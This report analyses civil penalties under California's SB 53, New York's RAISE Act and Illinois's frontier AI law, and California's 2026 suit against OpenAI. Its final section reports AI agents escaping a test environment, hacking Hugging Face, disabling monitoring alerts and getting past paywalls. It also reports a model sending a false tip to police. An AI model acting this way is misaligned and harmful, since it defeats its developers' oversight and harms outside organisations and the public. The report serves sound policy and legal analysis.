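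SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so an injured person can still bring a tort suit and seek punitive damages. Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53 to enforce its safety duties, but whistleblowers can sue under the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and can also recover legal fees. The whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

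The whistleblower rules could matter a great deal to enforcing the penalty, because outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a developer. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, and the incident reports they send to the state are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general's capacity is also modest. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its part of the bill, roughly twice the maximum penalty for one violation. The department said it couldn't cover the cost without new funding.

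### What counts as one violation

As with SB 1047, the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 doesn't define the term. It penalises a failure to report "an incident", which suggests one violation per incident, no matter how late the report is. A transparency report with five missing parts is probably also one violation, because it is a single non-compliant document. It is less clear whether a company that repeats the same false claim in a blog post, a safety report and a letter to a legislator has committed one violation or three.

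The number of violations is most open to argument when a company breaches its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to check a model weekly, then runs no checks for a year. The maximum penalty is $1 million if the broken promise counts as one violation, or $52 million if each missed check counts separately.

The same conduct can also violate several duties. A company that skips a promised test and then publishes a transparency report claiming to have run it has breached its framework and made a false statement. The attorney general could also argue that the report itself wasn't compliant, which would raise the maximum penalty to $3 million. The company would reply that the state was penalizing it three times for one failure. The law has no cap on the total and no rule against overlapping penalties, so a judge would have to decide, perhaps by using the severity test to keep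 the combined sum proportionate.

### How the $10 million maximum disappeared

In early July 2025, the draft bill still left the penalty amounts blank, both for ordinary violations and for wilful or reckless ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the scale of penalties that Wiener then agreed to. The amount depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

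| Violation | Maximum in the July draft | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without a material risk | $10,000, or nothing if the developer fixed a first violation within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing without a material risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

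In September, the legislature replaced this scale with a single $1 million ceiling. Any summary that gives SB 53's maximum as $10 million is based on a draft. The codified text, California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2025), has only the $1 million figure.

The maximum fell only for developers that knowingly created a serious danger more than once, though the change is usually described as a cut. For an unknowing and harmless violation, it rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the developer lost its 30 days to fix the problem. The trade groups complained that the bill now imposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their complaint overstates the danger, since $1 million is a maximum and a judge who had to consider severity would be unlikely to impose it for a late form. The attorney general can now seek more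 than $10,000 for a harmless violation without proving what the company knew.

For deterring catastrophes, though, the highest penalties matter most. A company that commits a second knowing and dangerous violation after paying for the first is close to the conscious disregard for safety that can justify punitive damages. The July draft set a penalty ten times larger for such a company. Even $10 million would have been too little in the earlier example, because a 25% chance of paying it comes to $2.5 million, half the cost of the tests.

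According to the committee's September analysis, the lower maximum was one of more than a dozen changes made in response to opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal risks confidential. They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which in July had included any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

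Losing independent audits probably weakened the penalty as much as lowering the maximum did. From 2030, the July draft would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety plans. The auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general, providing regular evidence of breaches that companies have little reason to reveal. Without these summaries, the attorney general is less likely to discover violations, so the same maximum penalty deters less. The drafters had delayed the audits until 2030 because few qualified AI auditors existed, so removing them does not affect enforcement in the law's first years.

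Wiener got a law in return, but the main industry groups still didn't support it. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the Consumer Technology Association urged Newsom to veto it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying. The committee's list supports that account in general terms, but it doesn't show who asked for the lower maximum or what they offered in exchange.

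### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own framework

The first public test of the duty to follow a safety framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

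OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

If this had gone to court, the judge would have had to decide what OpenAI's document required before deciding whether OpenAI had done it. SB 53 has no rule for reading an unclear framework, but it tells courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. That might favour the stricter reading, since a developer could otherwise write an unclear promise and choose its meaning later. OpenAI could reply that it shouldn't have to pay for breaking a promise it never meant to make. The audits in the July draft would have addressed this problem, because the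 auditor would have had to list any part of a safety plan that was too unclear to check.

By September, the Midas Project had alleged at least three breaches by OpenAI that year, according to the Romanian outlet Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relayed reporting by Fortune. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI was supposed to assign each kind a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no such levels for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

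OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. It described the newer framework as explaining how its practices met regulatory requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework had no separate assessment for loss of control.

This allegation looks easier to prove than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a published report contains a risk level. Proving it would still require showing that OpenAI had to publish the levels, not just assign them internally. The transparency report duty may help, since it requires a large developer to summarise the results of the assessments it conducts under its framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project, it could count one violation per release, for a maximum of $3 million, or one per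 missing level, for a maximum of $12 million.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, and to have stronger cybersecurity duties throughout a model's development.

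Both Constantin and Fortune (2026) describe this as a reversal for a company that had lobbied against the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging Face* (2026) is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones but never mentioned SB 53 by name. An expert interviewed by Fortune suggested that the new duties could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

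The reported proposals would give developers more duties without raising the maximum penalty for violating them. A developer that failed to monitor a model in training would presumably face the same $1 million ceiling. Capital still gave that figure in September 2026, but later readers would need to check whether a bill signed that autumn changed the section.

The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under section 22757.15. When he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The penalties he sought, $2,500 per violation according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), fall under a general consumer law that long predates frontier AI.

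## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law modelled on it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the frontier AI bill. The version passed that June allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has maximums of $1 million and $3 million. Illinois adopted the same lower maximums in July 2026 but added an annual outside audit, which should make the state more likely to discover violations.

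### From a share of compute cost to a fixed sum

The bill Bores introduced in March 2025, as published by the New York State Senate, had a penalty much like SB 1047's. A developer could owe up to 5% of its compute cost for a first violation and up to 15% for any later one. Those percentages were half of SB 1047's, but they applied to the combined compute cost of every frontier model the developer had trained. Suppose a company had spent $200 million, $300 million and $500 million on compute to train three frontier models, and broke the rules with the cheapest. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million under SB 1047 and $50 million under the New York bill.

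This base reflected the company's size more than the danger of any one model. It also relied on the company's own figures, because the developer would have reported its total compute cost to the attorney general each year, along with an outside auditor's report on its compliance. The penalty required no harm or imminent threat, so the attorney general could have sued over a skipped test as soon as she learned of it.

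By June, fixed maximums had replaced the percentages. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) sets them at $10 million and $30 million, which equal 5% and 15% of $200 million. The maximum therefore rose for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training and fell for those that had spent more. For a company that had spent $2 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million.

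The June text also dropped the audits and the yearly reports of compute cost. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, had singled out the audits as an obstacle to innovation. Dropping these requirements may have contributed to the removal of the percentage, since the attorney general would no longer have received a regular figure to apply it to. The June text also omitted two provisions resembling SB 1047's, one against contracts that shift liability onto users and one against corporate structures designed to avoid paying.

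Even so, the June bill went further than SB 53 by banning developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes the model committed without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek the penalty for breaking the ban before anyone was hurt, and could also ask a court to stop the release. Under SB 53, a developer owes no penalty for releasing a dangerous model if it has followed its own framework and told the truth about it.

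### What Hochul sought and what the sponsors gave up

New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to seek a near-total rewrite of the RAISE Act. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened with a proposal almost identical to SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) relays reports that she threatened to veto the bill otherwise.

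Governor Hochul's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection explains a wish for clearer duties better than a wish for a lower fine. But *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) lists the penalties among the key provisions she negotiated, and reports that she pressed them "substantially downward".

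Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The legislature passed the agreed changes in March 2026, and she signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

| | March 2025 bill | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can owe the main penalty | Developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
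| Maximum for a first violation | 5% of total compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | 15% of total compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Express power to seek an injunction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Express bar on private suits under the law | No | Yes | Yes |

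The final law dropped the sponsors' ban on unsafe releases and their compute-spending test for coverage, and it cut the penalty by 90 percent. It also narrowed the duty to report near misses. In the June bill, reportable "safety incidents" included the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses SB 53's narrower definition, under which a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

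In return they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, even if it isn't certain. They also won a new state office to oversee developers and slightly firmer language about safety frameworks. Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". If Hochul's opening proposal also copied California's penalty clause, the $3 million maximum for later violations was another small win, because SB 53's maximum is $1 million even for repeat violations.

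### Who can owe the penalty

In the March 2025 bill, a company's compute spending determined both whether it had duties and how much it could owe in penalties. In the June version, it determined only whether the company had duties. The final law replaces compute spending with SB 53's revenue test, so the $1 million and $3 million penalties can apply only to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

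The revenue test leaves out some companies that could build a dangerous model. City & State New York points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that the compute test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, where companies generally have lower revenue. For example, a start-up that had raised $5 billion and spent $1 billion on training, but had no revenue yet, could have owed $10 million for a first violation under the June bill. Under the final law, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general couldn't seek the main penalty if it failed to do so.

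The test is also based on the previous calendar year, so a company whose first product became a hit in February would not count as large until the following January. MultiState notes that the final law no longer covers a smaller model merely because its developer trained it to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

There are still good arguments for using revenue as the test. A company's accountants already calculate it, whereas the June test depended on the developer's estimate of what its computing power would have cost at market prices. A revenue test also doesn't cover fewer developers as computing power gets cheaper, and it counts a laboratory as large from the start if its parent company has high revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that sharing a test may make compliance easier for companies that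 operate in both states.

None of these arguments bears on how large the penalty should be. A legislature could use revenue to decide which companies are covered and still base the penalty on compute cost, revenue or the danger a violation created. New York changed the coverage test and cut the fine in the same deal, but the revenue test did not require a smaller fine.

### What the final law penalises

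The final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), penalises the same four failures as SB 53: non-compliant documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. As in California, the size of the penalty depends on severity, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove malice or harm.

A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each type of risk, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter in court, because a company that describes how it handles a risk has to name actual procedures, and the attorney general can then check whether it followed them.

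The penalty section, unlike the June version, has no injunction clause. If a developer keeps running a model without the safeguards it promised, the attorney general can seek $1 million and then up to $3 million for each later violation, but she would need another statute to get an order to stop the developer.

Private persons can't sue over a violation of the RAISE Act, though someone injured by a model can still bring a tort suit.

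The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and it must consider passing them to the attorney general. It can also write rules that require further reports. Since the penalty applies to any document required "under this article", the attorney general could probably seek it from a developer that ignored one of the office's reporting rules. The office can therefore extend the penalty to more conduct, but only the legislature can raise the amount.

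Each large frontier developer pays an annual assessment to cover its share of the cost of administering the law. This addresses a problem California left open. California's Department of Justice had said it couldn't absorb its costs without new money. It isn't clear, though, that New York's assessments could pay for the attorney general's lawsuits as well as the office's own work.

The office can also impose a small penalty of its own. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its major owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid assessments. At that rate, a company would owe $1 million after about two years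 and nine months. Wiley Rein's lawyers read the attorney general's penalty as also covering a missing statement. The daily charge is expressly "in addition to" other penalties, so under that reading a company that refused to file could face both.

### Higher penalties for repeat violations

Every version of New York's penalty tripled the maximum after the first violation, as SB 1047 did. Under the final law, the maximum for n violations is:

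**$1 million + $3 million × (n − 1)**

The company in the earlier example promised weekly checks and ran none for a year. If each missed check counts as a separate violation, its maximum penalty is $154 million, compared with $52 million under SB 53.

That figure assumes that the second missed check counts as a "subsequent" violation. The law doesn't define the word, and the company would argue that it means a violation committed after a court has penalised an earlier one, because only then has the company had a clear warning. If the court agreed, the maximum would probably be $1 million for each check missed that year, the same as in California.

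The company's reading would reduce the penalty in the first case but give the company more reason to comply afterwards. Losing once would add as much as $2 million to the penalty for each later violation. A company that expected to violate its framework four more times, with a 25% chance of discovery each time, would expect to pay up to $2 million more in later penalties, twice the maximum penalty in the first case.

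Escalation works best against small breaches that a company repeats, such as late reports. It does little to prevent catastrophe, because the violation that leads to a disaster may be the company's first. The $3 million maximum also doesn't depend on knowledge or danger, unlike the top tier in California's July 2025 draft, which required both. A company that twice publishes an incomplete document by mistake therefore faces a higher maximum than one that knowingly skips a vital test for the first time. A judge can adjust the penalty for severity only within those limits.

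### Illinois adds an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reports. According to the Daily Herald, the bill had passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the latest in a growing group of states that regulate frontier AI.

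The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows New York on most points that affect the penalty. The maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, only large frontier developers can owe them, and only the attorney general can sue. Developers pay fees to cover administrative costs and can owe $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. Lawmakers added an express bar on private suits during the bill's passage. The penalties go into a fund for the attorney general's compliance projects, which may give the office a somewhat stronger reason to bring cases.

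A company that breaks a promise in a framework it uses nationwide could violate all three states' laws at once. If all three attorneys general sued, and each court found a single violation, the combined maximum would be $3 million the first time and $7 million each time after that.

The audit requirement sets Illinois apart. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations.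 Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Failing to have the audit is itself a penalised violation, the only addition to New York's list of four.

### How audits change the value of a fixed fine

A company that thinks only about the fine compares what it saves by breaking a rule with the penalty F multiplied by the chance q that the state finds out and wins:

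**expected penalty = q × F**

A legislature can raise either number. Suppose the attorney general would discover a skipped test 25% of the time without help, and an auditor would independently discover it 60% of the time. The skipped test goes unnoticed only if both miss it, which happens 30% of the time (0.75 × 0.40). Adding the auditor therefore raises the chance of discovery from 25% to 70%. The table gives the expected penalty for one violation if the court always imposes the maximum.

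| Maximum penalty | 25% chance of discovery | 70% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in New York and Illinois) | $0.25 million | $0.7 million |
| $3 million (later violation in New York and Illinois) | $0.75 million | $2.1 million |
| $10 million (first violation in New York's June 2025 bill) | $2.5 million | $7 million |
| $30 million (later violation in New York's June 2025 bill) | $7.5 million | $21 million |

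If the tests cost $5 million, as in the earlier examples, the audit nearly triples the expected penalty in Illinois, but the company still saves money by skipping them. It would save money even if it were certain to be caught, because it would pay at most $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. With the $10 million maximum from New York's June bill, the audit would make skipping the tests unprofitable. New York's legislators had dropped the audit before they passed that maximum, so no version of the bill included both.

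Audits can still do much to encourage cheaper precautions. A company that could save $500,000 by skipping a check would skip it if the chance of discovery were 25%, but run it if the chance were 70%. Audits also make escalating penalties more effective. Once an auditor has reported a breach and the attorney general has won a penalty for it, the same breach a year later is a subsequent violation on any reading of the term.

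An audit report could also support a claim for punitive damages in a private lawsuit. In California, these damages usually depend on what a company's officers knew, and an executive who has received a report describing a missing safeguard can't easily claim ignorance. If the company ignores the report and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use it as evidence of conscious disregard.

The 60% chance used above for an Illinois auditor catching a breach is only an assumption, and the real rate is uncertain. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even though its fee doesn't depend on the result. The audit report has to describe only "material" deviations, whereas New York's March 2025 bill required auditors to list any non-compliance they identified. The audit also doesn't cover the separate duty to report critical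 safety incidents, so a company that hid one might pass. The attorney general may have to work from a redacted copy, because the law lets the developer keep its redactions even when the state asks for the report.

Illinois has other ways to find violations. Incident reports go directly to the attorney general as well as to the emergency agency, and the law protects employees who report violations or catastrophic dangers. New York's final law has no whistleblower section. According to MultiState, Bores said his office believed the state's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct.

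A company with many violations to hide might prefer to skip the audit. Five violations found by an auditor could cost it up to $13 million, while a first failure to hold an audit costs at most $1 million. The missing report would be obvious, and the attorney general would probably start asking questions, but would have to find the violations without an auditor's help.

Even a thorough auditor can only compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer wrote, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a New York bill that would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as in committee that month.

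## California's 2026 suit against OpenAI under general consumer law

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions). He sued under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both long predate frontier AI. The UCL's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But a court might find hundreds of thousands of UCL violations, so OpenAI could owe anything from a trivial sum to billions of dollars.

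### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

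According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may vary a lot in seriousness. In one alleged incident in June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. In another, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

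### Why the state said SB 53 didn't require a report

California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control are both on the law's list of catastrophic conduct, but three of its four kinds of critical safety incident also require actual harm, and the attack doesn't appear to have caused enough.

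| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No, because the press reports mention no deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not, because the harm would have to come from an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
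| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, for lack of a death or injury, although OpenAI did lose control |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Arguable |

Deception is reportable even if nobody gets hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking through a technical barrier isn't necessarily deception, so if the agents only exploited a flaw in the test environment, OpenAI could say they had defeated its controls without deceiving anyone. The state would have a better argument if the agents also hid what they were doing from the company's monitoring systems.

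OpenAI might also argue that the test was designed to elicit attempts to get past security, since it was measuring the models' hacking skills. This argument seems weaker, because testers can ask a model to hack a practice target without asking it to deceive them. The attack is strong evidence of increased risk, because hundreds of agents cooperated against a real company and the developer didn't notice for days.

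The state's reading is clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident and defensible but not obviously right about deception. A later incident may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, Bonta says OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

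Under a broader definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack within 15 days, so Bonta would have started his investigation with a formal account of it. He could also have sought up to $1 million for each incident that OpenAI failed to report on time. If all 80 losses of control had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none of them, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million. New York's June 2025 bill had a broader definition that would probably have covered the attack, but the final law dropped it.

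Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that Newsom should have chosen the original, SB 1047. Under that bill, if the state had proved that OpenAI broke a safety duty and that this caused the break-in, OpenAI would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a model with $1 billion of training compute. But proving the breach might have been hard, since many of the bill's safety duties required only reasonable care.

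### Bonta's two claims

In the UCL claim, Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it let agents enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but Bonta says it removed safeguards from the models during experiments. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.

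In a private suit for punitive damages, it would matter a great deal whether a company "ignored" or "missed" evidence of escaped agents. A company that saw the evidence and carried on may owe punitive damages, while one that never noticed it may only have been careless. Bonta can win civil penalties without proving which happened, because a practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

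This also spares Bonta having to prove that OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. Hacking is a federal crime, but criminal liability generally depends on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI has described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times. Bonta instead bases his case on the company's decisions about how to test the models and what to tell the public about those tests.

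Under California law, a public nuisance is something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing is a nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. That reasoning resembles the economic argument for liability. The California Attorney General's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects to making the public "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. For example, a hospital that buys extra security against escaped agents is paying a cost that OpenAI created.

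The nuisance claim is probably the more uncertain of the two. The state can point to actual intrusions, but much of its case concerns attacks that might happen later, for example on power grids or hospitals. OpenAI could reply that testing dangerous models before release has great social value because developers learn from it what safeguards the models need. Bonta would answer that he objects only to unsafe tests. The court would then have to decide how secure a test environment must be, and neither statute sets a detailed standard.

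### What the state wants from OpenAI

Bonta is asking for several remedies:

- injunctions, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models;
- abatement, meaning removal of the nuisance;
- restitution of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition;
- disgorgement, or surrender of the profits it made from the alleged misconduct; and
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

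The injunction might improve safety more than the penalties would. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, sees two possible benefits from the case. A judge could order better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that evidence out of public view.

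Discovery matters because the two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta says the company has answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

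Disgorgement could in principle cost OpenAI more than the penalties, but the amount is hard to predict because an internal test doesn't earn money by itself. The state would have to show that some of OpenAI's profits came from its misleading statements, for instance because customers bought subscriptions after believing its safety claims, or from money it saved by testing carelessly.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals.

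Other companies have reportedly had similar problems. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed their own UCL suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Failures at other companies don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people. If every laboratory loses control of its agents, one that promises constant oversight may be misleading the public even more seriously.

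The advocacy groups are asking only for an injunction. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the UCL, so only a public prosecutor could make OpenAI pay $2,500 per violation.

On 22 November, Bonta accused OpenAI in his weekly newsletter of putting growth and speed ahead of safety and disregarding "red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He had made the same case before, and the report mentions no ruling or settlement.

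### Whether the complaint uses SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and Civil Code section 3494, which concerns the abatement of public nuisances, but not SB 53. Bonta could still allege a breach of SB 53 as part of his UCL claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it breaks some other law. However, the Los Angeles Times describes the claim as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, and neither it nor the Associated Press mentions an allegation under SB 53.

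Some of the conduct Bonta alleges is close to what SB 53 penalises. He says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and made misleading statements about its safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, was already public when the attack happened.

The match isn't exact, because a company can break an internal policy without breaking its published framework, and SB 53 covers a false claim about test environments only if it concerns catastrophic risk. The UCL also lacks SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an inaccurate blog post might be lawful under SB 53 but "fraudulent" under the UCL. OpenAI would probably argue that the legislature meant SB 53, as the newer and more specific law, to determine which safety statements a developer can be penalised for. Bonta could reply that SB 53 adds to existing duties instead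 of replacing them.

### How $2,500 becomes $2.5 billion

The maximum penalty depends on the number of violations, v, and the number of defendants, d, that committed them:

**maximum penalty = $2,500 × v × d**

The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for up to 100 more. The table shows what each named defendant could owe under three ways of counting. The figure of one million misled Californians is an assumption, chosen to show the scale.

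| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum if both are liable for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian misled about safety | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Counting each loss of control as a violation is simple, but the maximum UCL penalty for all 80 incidents would be $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. Even that total might be too high, since some incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI's own systems or had nothing to do with an unfair practice. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single violation.

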